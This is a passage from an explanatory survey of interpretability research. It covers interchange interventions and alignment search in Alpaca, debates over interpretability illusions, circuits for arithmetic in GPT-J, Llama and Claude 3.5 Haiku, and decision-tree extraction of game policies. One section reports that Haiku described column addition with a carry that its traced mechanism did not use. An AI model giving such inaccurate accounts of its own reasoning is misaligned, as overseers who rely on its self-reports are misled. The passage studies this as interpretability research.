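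One swap proves little, since replacing all the activations might have had the same effect. The test therefore uses many pairs of prompts, including pairs with different bounds. For example, a second prompt might have bounds of 6.00 and 9.00 and an amount of 7.00. This amount and the 3.50 in the original prompt both pass both boundary checks, so the correct answer to each prompt is yes, and swapping the result of a check should not change it. But swapping in the second prompt's midpoint, 7.50, should change the original prompt's answer to no, because 3.50 is 4.00 away from that midpoint and half the distance between the original bounds is only 3.625.

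Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. It is a stricter test than fidelity because the algorithm has to predict what a particular part of the network does, as well as the network's output. Like fidelity, it depends on which inputs the researchers choose.

### Finding the directions that carry a variable

Alpaca has 4,096 activations for each token in each layer, and a variable may be spread over many of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for directions in the space of activations instead of single neurons. If *v* is a direction of length one, the product *v*·*h* measures how far a list of activations *h* extends along it. A swap along *v* changes only this quantity:

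$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\, v$$

The base is the prompt the network is answering, and the source is the prompt that supplies the new value. For variables that need several directions, DAS rotates the whole space, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. For Alpaca, the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries.

DAS learns the rotation by making many swaps, comparing Alpaca's answers with the algorithm's, and adjusting the rotation so that they agree more often. Alpaca's weights stay fixed. Wu and colleagues' version also learns how many directions each variable needs. In the successful cases, each variable needed 5 to 10% of the space.

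The search is thus trained on the algorithm's answers. A high IIA could mean that the network contains the variable, or only that adjusting millions of numbers during the search was enough to produce the desired answers.

### What the search found in Alpaca

The researchers limited the distance between the bounds to a range Alpaca handled well, and it then answered 85% of the prompts correctly. They searched at seven layers and several tokens, and kept the best of three runs. For comparison, they measured IIA with random rotations.

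| Algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with random rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Random rotations score well above zero because there are only two answers and many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. The boundary checks scored 0.36 to 0.40 above this baseline, and the other two algorithms scored 0.10 to 0.12 above it. Choosing the best of many places and runs would produce some gain even without real structure. The first boundary algorithm is the second with one of the checks left undescribed, so the two are compatible.

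Both boundary algorithms scored slightly above Alpaca's own accuracy, which is possible because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. But Alpaca's mistakes usually lower the IIA of an algorithm that is always right. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the highest IIA for the two boundary checks was 0.71. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. An algorithm that also predicted the mistakes could in principle reach an IIA of 1, but they did not look for one.

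Tests on changed prompts provide stronger evidence. The researchers trained a rotation for the lower-bound check with the bounds fixed at 5.49 and 8.49, then tested it with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. The highest IIA was 0.94 with the original bounds and 0.95 with the new ones. For the two checks together, the highest IIA was still 0.83 when irrelevant text preceded the instructions, and also when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

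An untrained network shows why such tests are necessary. Wu and colleagues ran the search on a model with Alpaca's architecture but random weights. This model got almost none of the prompts right, yet the IIA still reached 69% at some tokens, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). The search had found directions that pushed the output towards "yes" or "no", and it could also find directions that pushed it towards "dog" or "give". The IIA fell to zero on all the changed prompts.

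A low IIA is harder to interpret because the search may miss a variable that is there, particularly if the network does not store it linearly. Researchers can also test only the algorithms they think of.

### One network, several algorithms

The scores for Alpaca are averages, so an IIA of 0.7 might mean either that an algorithm is right for 70% of inputs or that it is slightly wrong for all of them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger studied this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), using GPT-2 small, which they trained further until it could add any three whole numbers from 1 to 10 without error.

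The tested algorithms differ in what the network has already added up at a given layer. Suppose the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 5 + 1 + 6. If some directions carry only the second number, copying their values from the source into the base should give 2 + 1 + 4 = 7. If they carry the sum of the first two numbers, the result should be 6 + 4 = 10. If they carry the total, the result should be 5 + 1 + 6 = 12.

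Up to layer 4, the researchers could find each of the three numbers separately with high IIA. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, every partial sum matched the results of some swaps but not others. The sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can use the first number, but not the third, while it processes the second.

The algorithm that stores only the total had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every layer. This result is trivial and doesn't explain how the network adds, because swapping everything that determines the answer always transfers the answer.

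Pîslar and colleagues therefore allowed the algorithm to vary between inputs. For each algorithm, they ranked the inputs by how many of their swaps succeeded, and added inputs to a group for as long as the group's average IIA stayed above a chosen level. They assigned the largest group to its algorithm and repeated the procedure with the remaining inputs. They assigned any inputs that fitted no other algorithm to the trivial one.

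Lowering the required IIA gives more inputs a real explanation, but one that is wrong more often. In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated 64 logical expressions with "and", "or" and "not". At an IIA of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the expressions, while one combination of two algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%. At an IIA of 80%, every algorithm covered all of them. The sums showed the same pattern at layer 7.

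Pîslar and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the network represents different quantities for different inputs. But their method groups inputs by which swaps work, so the groups might not follow any rule a person could state. Without such a rule, the result is a list of inputs and their matching algorithms, which is more like a lookup table than an explanation.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

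A rotation is only one way of matching activations to an algorithm's variables. The definition of causal abstraction permits any map that can be reversed, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
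- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer preserves all information about the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to give each variable its own place and leave at least one neuron per layer unused.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can do the algorithm's computation itself. Suppose someone wants to show that Alpaca uses midpoints. Every prompt produces a distinct pattern of activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the prompt from the pattern, calculate the midpoint, and store it in one coordinate and the prompt in the others. After a swap, the reverse map uses the new midpoint and the old prompt to compute the algorithm's answer, then returns activations that make the network give that answer. Every swap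 then succeeds, even if the network never computes a midpoint.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory because some networks cannot produce every output, but earlier work suggests this rarely matters in practice.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can find it, so the researchers trained maps made of reversible neural networks with up to eight layers. The language model's task was to complete sentences like the earlier one in which John gives Mary a drink, where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA.

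The IIA was 100% for Pythia language models with random weights, at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. These models cannot do the task, which violates the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem does not guarantee this result. In other cases, the search failed to find a map that the theorem guarantees exists. For a small network that compares pairs of inputs, the search found no map with an IIA much above 50% for an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs, probably because the maps it tried were too small.

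### Limits on the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the IIA of an eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start, so the linear maps reflected something the network had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively convincing but cannot justify it formally, and even linear maps sometimes had an IIA higher than the model's accuracy. In their work on equivalent interpretations, Sun and Toneva allow only linear maps that never make a list of activations longer.

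Linear maps are a reasonable choice only if networks store variables along straight directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores nonlinearly. This is weak evidence that none exist, because most searches use linear maps, which would miss such variables. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables nonlinearly.

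Another remedy is to measure how complicated a map has to be. In the same Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only late in training, so the complexity required fell as the network learned the task. It is hard to decide how much extra complexity a higher IIA is worth. The same question arises in choosing the weight λ in the formula for surrogates, and it arose in an earlier debate about probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. That debate ended without an agreed answer.

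Testing a map on new inputs is a more practical check. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, the IIA was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read their order. But the same kind of map did well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed the problem. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in some way that should not matter to the algorithm, as the new bounds did for Alpaca.

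### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a network with one input, *x*, and three hidden units. The first and third units copy *x*, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals *x*. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could have one but never varies, so only the third determines the output.

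Now swap a value from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The two inputs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the swap turns this difference into an increase of 2 in each of the first two units. The second unit then adds 4 to the output. The swap succeeds perfectly for any pair of inputs, although it leaves the third unit untouched and uses a pathway inactive on every normal input. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

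The researchers looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, again using sentences in which one of two names is repeated. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLPs contribute little. But DAS found a direction among the MLP neurons of layer 8 along which swapping activations reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. Swapping the activations of all the neurons in that MLP did not reduce the preference. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%.

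They also found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that passed their checks. Swapping along it changed the model's answer to the other name in 74.8% of cases, and in 63.1% without the ignored part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They point out that the MLP direction changed the model's final answer in only 4.2% of cases, so by the standard of IIA the search had failed and nobody would have claimed to have found the variable there. They also criticise an experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way may only transfer one memorised answer.

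Wu and colleagues' main theoretical objection is that the test for illusions would also reject good directions. In the small network, the right direction is the third unit alone, and a swap along it gives 5. When they remove the part of this direction that the output weights ignore, the swap gives only 1.8, so the direction would count as an illusion. However, the original code rescales the remaining part to length one. Wu and colleagues mention this in a footnote and say that it makes the problem worse, but the rescaled swap gives 5 again, which removes the objection. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because the output of this network depends on only one direction, so the example is too simple to show which test is better.

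The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the paper it criticises. Both groups found the position of the name in the residual stream after layer 8 and almost nothing in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues write that the effect is strongest when the search has few examples to learn from.

The remaining disagreement is about what counts as part of a network's mechanism. Wu and colleagues regard the unexpected pathways as real facts about how the network represents information. In a longer version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) consider a related possibility, that the MLP contains two sets of directions that both carry the variable and normally cancel out. They find this implausible because their results suggest that such pairs would have to exist in almost every MLP between two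 parts of a network that exchange information. Under either description, a pathway that only a swap can activate is misleading if the goal is to learn how a network normally reaches its answers. Swapping the whole layer is an easy precaution. If that has no effect but swapping a direction within the layer does, that direction is suspect.

### Proposals from 2026

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, extend the idea of sorting inputs by how well an algorithm explains them. They connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, which the earlier method had no rule for doing.

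In one test, GPT-2 small had to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between symbols in the prompt. This is equivalent to "(A or C) and (B or C)", so the network might use either version. The researchers first searched for the final answer and found a candidate in layer 7 with an IIA of 0.78. The largest group of mutually compatible inputs consisted mostly of cases where "A and B" was false, which makes the answer the same as C. This suggested that the candidate carried C rather than the answer.

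The score fits this explanation. In the data, each comparison was true half the time. If a direction carries only C, a swap fails when C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between the two inputs. The probability of this is 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, so the expected IIA is 13/16, or about 0.81. A score of around 0.8 can therefore come from a direction that carries the wrong variable.

Li and colleagues next searched for "A and B" and found it with an almost perfect IIA. The alternative expression never computes this value, so finding it favours the first version.

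They also applied the method to larger models. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as who filled a cup. They hypothesised that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. This hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last one, but not for those in between. On inputs selected by position alone, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 90%.

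In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues looked for directions that encode the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within groups of cities that mostly shared a language, English or Spanish. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so directions that carried no information could score just as well. They therefore treat this case as a failure. A high IIA within a group is good evidence only if the variable takes different values in that group.

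Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that IIA uses only the algorithm's answer after a swap, so they replace the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. For multiple-choice questions, the list contains the labels of the four options, and the rule is that if the third option is right in the source, the network should choose the third option in the base. The method reads the expected answers from the network itself, so it needs no correct answers. It keeps the maps linear because of the theorem by Sutter and colleagues.

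With equal data and training, the method performed about as well as DAS on multiple-choice questions. It did better on science questions that the network got wrong. The researchers swapped directions from these questions into others and checked whether the network then chose the option in the same position as its original mistake. It did so in 85.9% of cases when they had trained the directions on the network's own answers, but in 72.1% when they had used the correct answers. Training on correct answers makes the directions less faithful to the network where it is wrong.

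This flexibility makes the symbolic model much weaker. A list of answers and a rule for swapping them can show where a network keeps a variable, but not how the network computes it. Muratore and Mathis also acknowledge that more than one set of directions may satisfy the same rule.

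## How language models add numbers

Addition is a good task for comparing human methods with learned ones because people already know a short, exact algorithm for it. To add 36 and 59 in columns, one adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 3 and 5 to get 9. The method needs only a table of single-digit sums and a carry of 0 or 1, and it works for numbers of any length. MIPS extracted the binary version of this algorithm from a recurrent network.

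Many language models read 36 as a single token rather than as separate digits, and when they add 59 to it, they must produce 95 as a single token too. GPT-J, which has six billion weights, does this for numbers up to 361, and Llama-3.1-8B does it for numbers up to 999. Researchers who examined the internals of such models found methods of addition that work without a carry.

### Many narrow rules

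Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They took prompts that the model answered correctly, such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the activations of one part of the model at a time with those from other prompts, and measured how the probabilities of the answers changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by a normalised score for the right answer. They call this measure faithfulness, but it is fidelity on prompts that the model gets right.

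About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough in these MLPs. Many of them respond to a simple pattern. One neuron is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even.

Crude rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose that for 36 + 59, one neuron raises the scores of all numbers from 90 to 99, another raises the scores of odd numbers, and a third raises the scores of multiples of five. Only 95, the correct sum, gets all three increases.

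The researchers listed rule types by hand and matched neurons to them automatically. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator, 91% fitted at least one type. A neuron fitted a type if the prompts that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the rule covers, so a match allows frequent exceptions. Accuracy on the prompts a type covers was 95%, and switching off all neurons of that type lowered it by 29 percentage points on average, a larger drop than on other prompts. The model still got most of the answers right, partly because several types of rule contribute to each answer.

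### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent a single number. They recorded GPT-J's residual stream for the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns. The strongest repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a period of 100 and a straight line, and modelled the activations for a number *a* as weighted sums of nine functions:

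$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalised helix.

Numbers on circles can be added by rotation. For 36, the hand on the dial with ten positions points to 6. Adding 59 turns the hand nine places, for the 9 in 59, past 0 to 5, which is the last digit of the answer. The dial with two positions shows that the answer is odd, and the one with 100 positions points to 95. Earlier research had found this "Clock" algorithm in small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after a fixed limit.

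To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, ran GPT-J on it, replaced the activations for that number with ones calculated from the formula for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original activations, 6.13 for their nine main directions of variation, and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula does not work merely because it is flexible enough to fit anything.

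In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers, *a* and *b*, to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The total input to each important neuron roughly follows a formula made of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. When these formulas replaced the true inputs, GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had with the true inputs.

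Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the rotation itself. They suspect that the MLPs use an identity such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

but the evidence covers the quantities before and after this step, not the multiplications. The evidence for the ripple-carry adder has the same limit.

### The replacement model behind circuit tracing

In both of these studies, the researchers chose beforehand which pattern to look for. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's method in *Circuit Tracing*. It involves training a more readable substitute for part of the network and then examining what the substitute has learned.

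The substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, replaces the MLPs' neurons with a much larger set of features. It computes each feature from the residual stream at one layer and switches it on only above a threshold. Active features contribute to the transcoder's estimates of the MLP outputs at that layer and all later layers. The transcoder is trained to match the original MLPs' outputs, with a penalty that keeps most features off. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active for each token.

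The replacement model keeps the original's attention heads. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude trivial predictions, the researchers used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. The figure therefore doesn't cover the original's mistakes, and agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

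A model whose answer differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original MLP's. They also fix the attention patterns and layer-normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Like the complete AND-OR sum, it would match however bad the features were, because the error terms contain whatever the features miss.

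The error terms can't be traced back to anything. In one example from the small model, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced through features to the prompt, and the rest came from error terms. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. People also have to name each feature by looking at texts that activate it, and then group similar features by hand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

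The traced route may also be simpler than the one the network takes, because a single transcoder feature can act on many later layers and so replace a long chain of steps with one. The researchers therefore treat each traced route as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. When they switched off a feature, the effects on other features matched the strengths of the traced connections fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

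### A rough size and a last digit

Addition suits this method because the researchers can plot each feature's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The plot shows every case within that range in which the feature is active, so labelling it takes less guesswork than labelling most features.

Ameisen and colleagues found two main routes by which Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One combines "about 36" with "about 60" and reaches "the sum is near 92". The other combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and reaches "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method gives the correct sum whenever the estimate is less than five away from it. The estimate replaces the carry, which decides between 85 and 95 in column addition.

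Haiku needs the intermediate feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" because of a limit on what one step can detect. If a feature's total input is one amount for the first number plus another for the second, *f*(*a*, *b*) = *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*), then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If a feature detected a sum of 5, both terms on the left would be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore first has to recognise particular combinations of inputs, much like entries in a table of single-digit sums.

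The researchers tested the two routes by reversing the sign of some features. When they reversed "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit but kept the original size. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. These features never take negative values in a normal run, so the exact answers are hard to interpret. A more reliable finding is that the last-digit and size routes each stayed mostly intact when the researchers changed the other's features.

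Better evidence comes from texts that contain no written sum. The same "6 plus 9" feature is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token is the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998.

### How the model explains its answer

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described column addition, including the carried 1. They then traced the answer 95 in that same conversation and found the same features as before, which didn't match the model's description. They suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do sums through whatever changes to its weights improve its predictions, so its explanation need not match its method.

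Haiku's explanation is a symbolic model. It has perfect fidelity on every sum that Haiku gets right, because column addition always gives the right answer, but it is not faithful. One step, that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, has a counterpart in the network, but the researchers found no feature that corresponds to the carry. This is a single example, and something like a carry could be hidden in the error terms, but a correct and fluent explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

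### Months, weekdays and hours

"What month is six months after August?" is also an addition problem, but its answers form a cycle of 12. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 (for August) to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays on circles of their own, so the model could instead have moved six places around the month circle.

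They first used the rotation search that had found the boundary checks in Alpaca. The model combined the two inputs in the MLP of layer 18 for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The circle of months did not reappear at the last position until layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to have used it to add.

Feucht and colleagues next swapped activations between tasks. Moving the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made Llama answer "February". In the other direction, moving the result for "six months after August" into a plain sum made it answer 14. This worked in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. They suggest that Llama does not represent the hundreds when it works with months. The circles they found fit this explanation, because their periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same place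 on every circle.

In layer 18, 28 neurons perform most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow, and together the arrows point to the sum's place on the circle for that period.

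These neurons may also perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one weighted sum depends mainly on the month, day or hour and the other on the number to be added. Their product is the kind that the cosine identity requires. For plain addition, however, both weighted sums depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons, so the match with the identity is less clear.

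The smaller circles help Llama distinguish the right answer from its neighbours. Consecutive numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100, but 36 degrees apart on the circle of ten and 180 degrees apart on the circle of two. When the researchers switched off the two neurons for odd and even, Llama gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right answer.

### Whether the accounts conflict

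One study found rules and another found circles, but both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't explain the contrast. The rules and circles largely describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron that responds when the sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule and also responds to one place on the circle of ten. Ameisen and colleagues similarly regard their rough and exact routes as a version of the Clock, in which the circle of 100 gives the size and the smaller circles give the last digit.

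These descriptions don't fully match the models. Waves poorly describe some important features in Haiku, which respond to sums that begin with 9 or 95. In GPT-J, the helix did worse than the main directions of variation on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5. Nikankin and colleagues consider circles only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark concede that the Clock may be one of several methods.

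Researchers still disagree about whether the parts form a single algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of separate rules, while a Clock needs its neurons to work together. The 28 neurons support the Clock view for Llama-3.1-8B, because nothing would make independent rules fall into groups whose arrows add up to the correct angle. Other models may differ, especially those that handle digits separately. Gemma-2-9B, for example, makes every digit its own token, so it also needs a way to combine digits.

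### Equations fitted to a model's answers

Tan and colleagues used their SymTorch software to study arithmetic from the outside. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to add pairs of three-digit numbers and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its answers. The correct formula, *x*₀ + *x*₁, was among the candidates, but the selection score favoured a longer one. For its values to be anywhere near a sum, one has to read it as *x*₀ plus *x*₁ times this factor, where ε is a very small number:

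$$1.07 + \frac{1}{x_0 - 70.16} - \varepsilon\left(x_1 + \frac{1}{\sin x_1 + 0.80}\right)$$

Tan and colleagues conclude that the model mostly adds correctly but makes some systematic errors. Some of the recorded answers must have been wrong, because otherwise the plain sum would have matched them all and a longer formula could not have done better. But the longer formula's extra terms are poor evidence of what the errors were.

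The fraction that contains 70.16, for example, falls smoothly from 0.034 to 0.001 between 100 and 999. Nothing special happens in that range, because no three-digit number is near 70.16. The sine repeats about every 6.28 numbers, which matches none of the periods that other studies found in language models. The search could not have found a wave with a period of ten, because a sine could contain only a single variable or constant. It also had no operation for extracting a digit, and so no simple way to express a forgotten carry, which makes an answer wrong by exactly 10 or 100.

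Although the prompt asked for only a number, the model often wrote out its reasoning in replies of up to 250 tokens, and a text-matching program extracted the final number. The formula therefore covers this written reasoning and any extraction mistakes, as well as the model's internal arithmetic. If the extra terms described a real bias, they should reappear when the search is repeated and predict wrong answers for new pairs of numbers. Tan and colleagues report neither check, so the terms are more likely to come from the fitting than from the model.

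They applied the same method to counting the 1s in a string of six binary digits, but the correct formula was not among the candidates. They suggest a link to theorems about transformers that cannot count exactly. But these theorems concern strings of any length, and there are only 64 strings of six binary digits. Listing the model's answers for all 64 would show every error without a formula.

### Predicting wrong answers

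"It adds" is a very short symbolic model. It always gives the correct sum, so its fidelity, the share of sums on which it agrees with a network, equals the network's accuracy. For sums of two numbers below 100, Kantamneni and Tegmark measured accuracies of 98.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B. "It adds" is therefore good enough to predict what Llama will usually answer, but its fidelity is zero on the sums that a network gets wrong.

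The more detailed accounts should do better on wrong answers, but the researchers built and tested them mostly on correct ones. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong matched more rules on average. The neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer on those prompts, on average, but this difference is little help in predicting which sums the model will get wrong.

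The study of months, weekdays and hours comes closest to explaining errors. Llama's accuracy depends strongly on how far the sum exceeds one full cycle (12 months, 7 days or 24 hours).

| Task | Sum in first cycle | Sum in second cycle | Sum in third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

Llama's internal sum is often right even when its answer is wrong. For "twenty months after October", Llama gives the wrong month, but moving its internal result into a plain sum produces the correct total, 30. Across the month questions that Llama got wrong, this method gave the correct total 63% of the time. Many of the errors therefore arise when Llama converts the total back into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not examine how it makes this conversion, so their account predicts when Llama is likely to fail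 but not which wrong month it will give.

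## Game-playing agents and concepts people lack

A network that plays a game is harder to copy than one that adds two numbers. It has to choose many actions in a row, and each action changes the situation in which it chooses next, so a mistake can affect later choices, whereas a mistake on one sum has no effect on the next. The strongest game-playing networks also play better than any person, so they may use concepts that people have no words for.

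### Policies and compounding errors

A policy is a function from situations to actions. In chess, it gives a move for every position. Networks usually learn policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays the game repeatedly and training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely.

The obvious way to copy a policy is to record the network's games and fit a decision tree to its choices. If the tree disagrees with the network in 1% of the recorded situations, and disagreements are independent, it will match the network throughout a 1,000-step game only about once in 23,000 games. After the first disagreement, the game may reach a situation that never occurs when the network plays. The tree was not fitted to such situations, so the 1% figure no longer applies and further mistakes become more likely.

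In the worst case, a mistake forfeits all the reward from the rest of the game. If a game has *T* steps and the chance of a first mistake at each step is at most ε, the expected loss can reach about

$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

Doubling the length of a game can therefore quadruple the harm done by the copy's mistakes. Measuring fidelity on the network's own games misses this effect, because the tree's mistakes don't change what happens next in those games.

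### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, present VIPER, a method that collects training examples from the tree's own games:

1. The network plays several games, and VIPER fits a first tree to its choices.
2. The tree plays, and VIPER records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
3. VIPER adds these examples to the earlier ones and draws a new training set from them, favouring situations where a wrong action is costly.
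4. VIPER fits a new tree and returns to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the best tree.

An older method, DAGGER, also collects examples from the copy's games but gives them all the same weight. VIPER weights a situation *s* by

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected future reward if the player takes action *a* now and the network chooses every later action, and *V*(*s*) is the expected reward if the network also chooses the current action. In Pong, where each player moves a paddle to return a ball, the weight is close to zero while the ball is moving away, because all actions are then about equally good. It is large when the ball is about to pass the paddle.

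An example from Bastani and colleagues shows why the weights matter. A corridor has ten squares on each side of the start. A door in the ninth square to the left leads to a prize of 33 points, and the right end has a prize of 32.5. The best policy is to go left and take the door. Always going left agrees with this policy in 10 of the 11 squares visited but misses the door and wins nothing, while always going right agrees with it in only one of 11 and wins 32.5 points.

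| Task | Nodes in tree | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,189 | 4,014 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, about ten times as many as VIPER.

Bastani and colleagues report scores but not how often the trees and the networks choose the same action. A tree and a network can score equally while choosing different actions, because there can be many ways to play perfectly. In Atari Pong, their inputs also differ, because the network receives the screen image while the tree receives numbers such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. The results show that a tree can replace the network, but provide little evidence about how the network plays.

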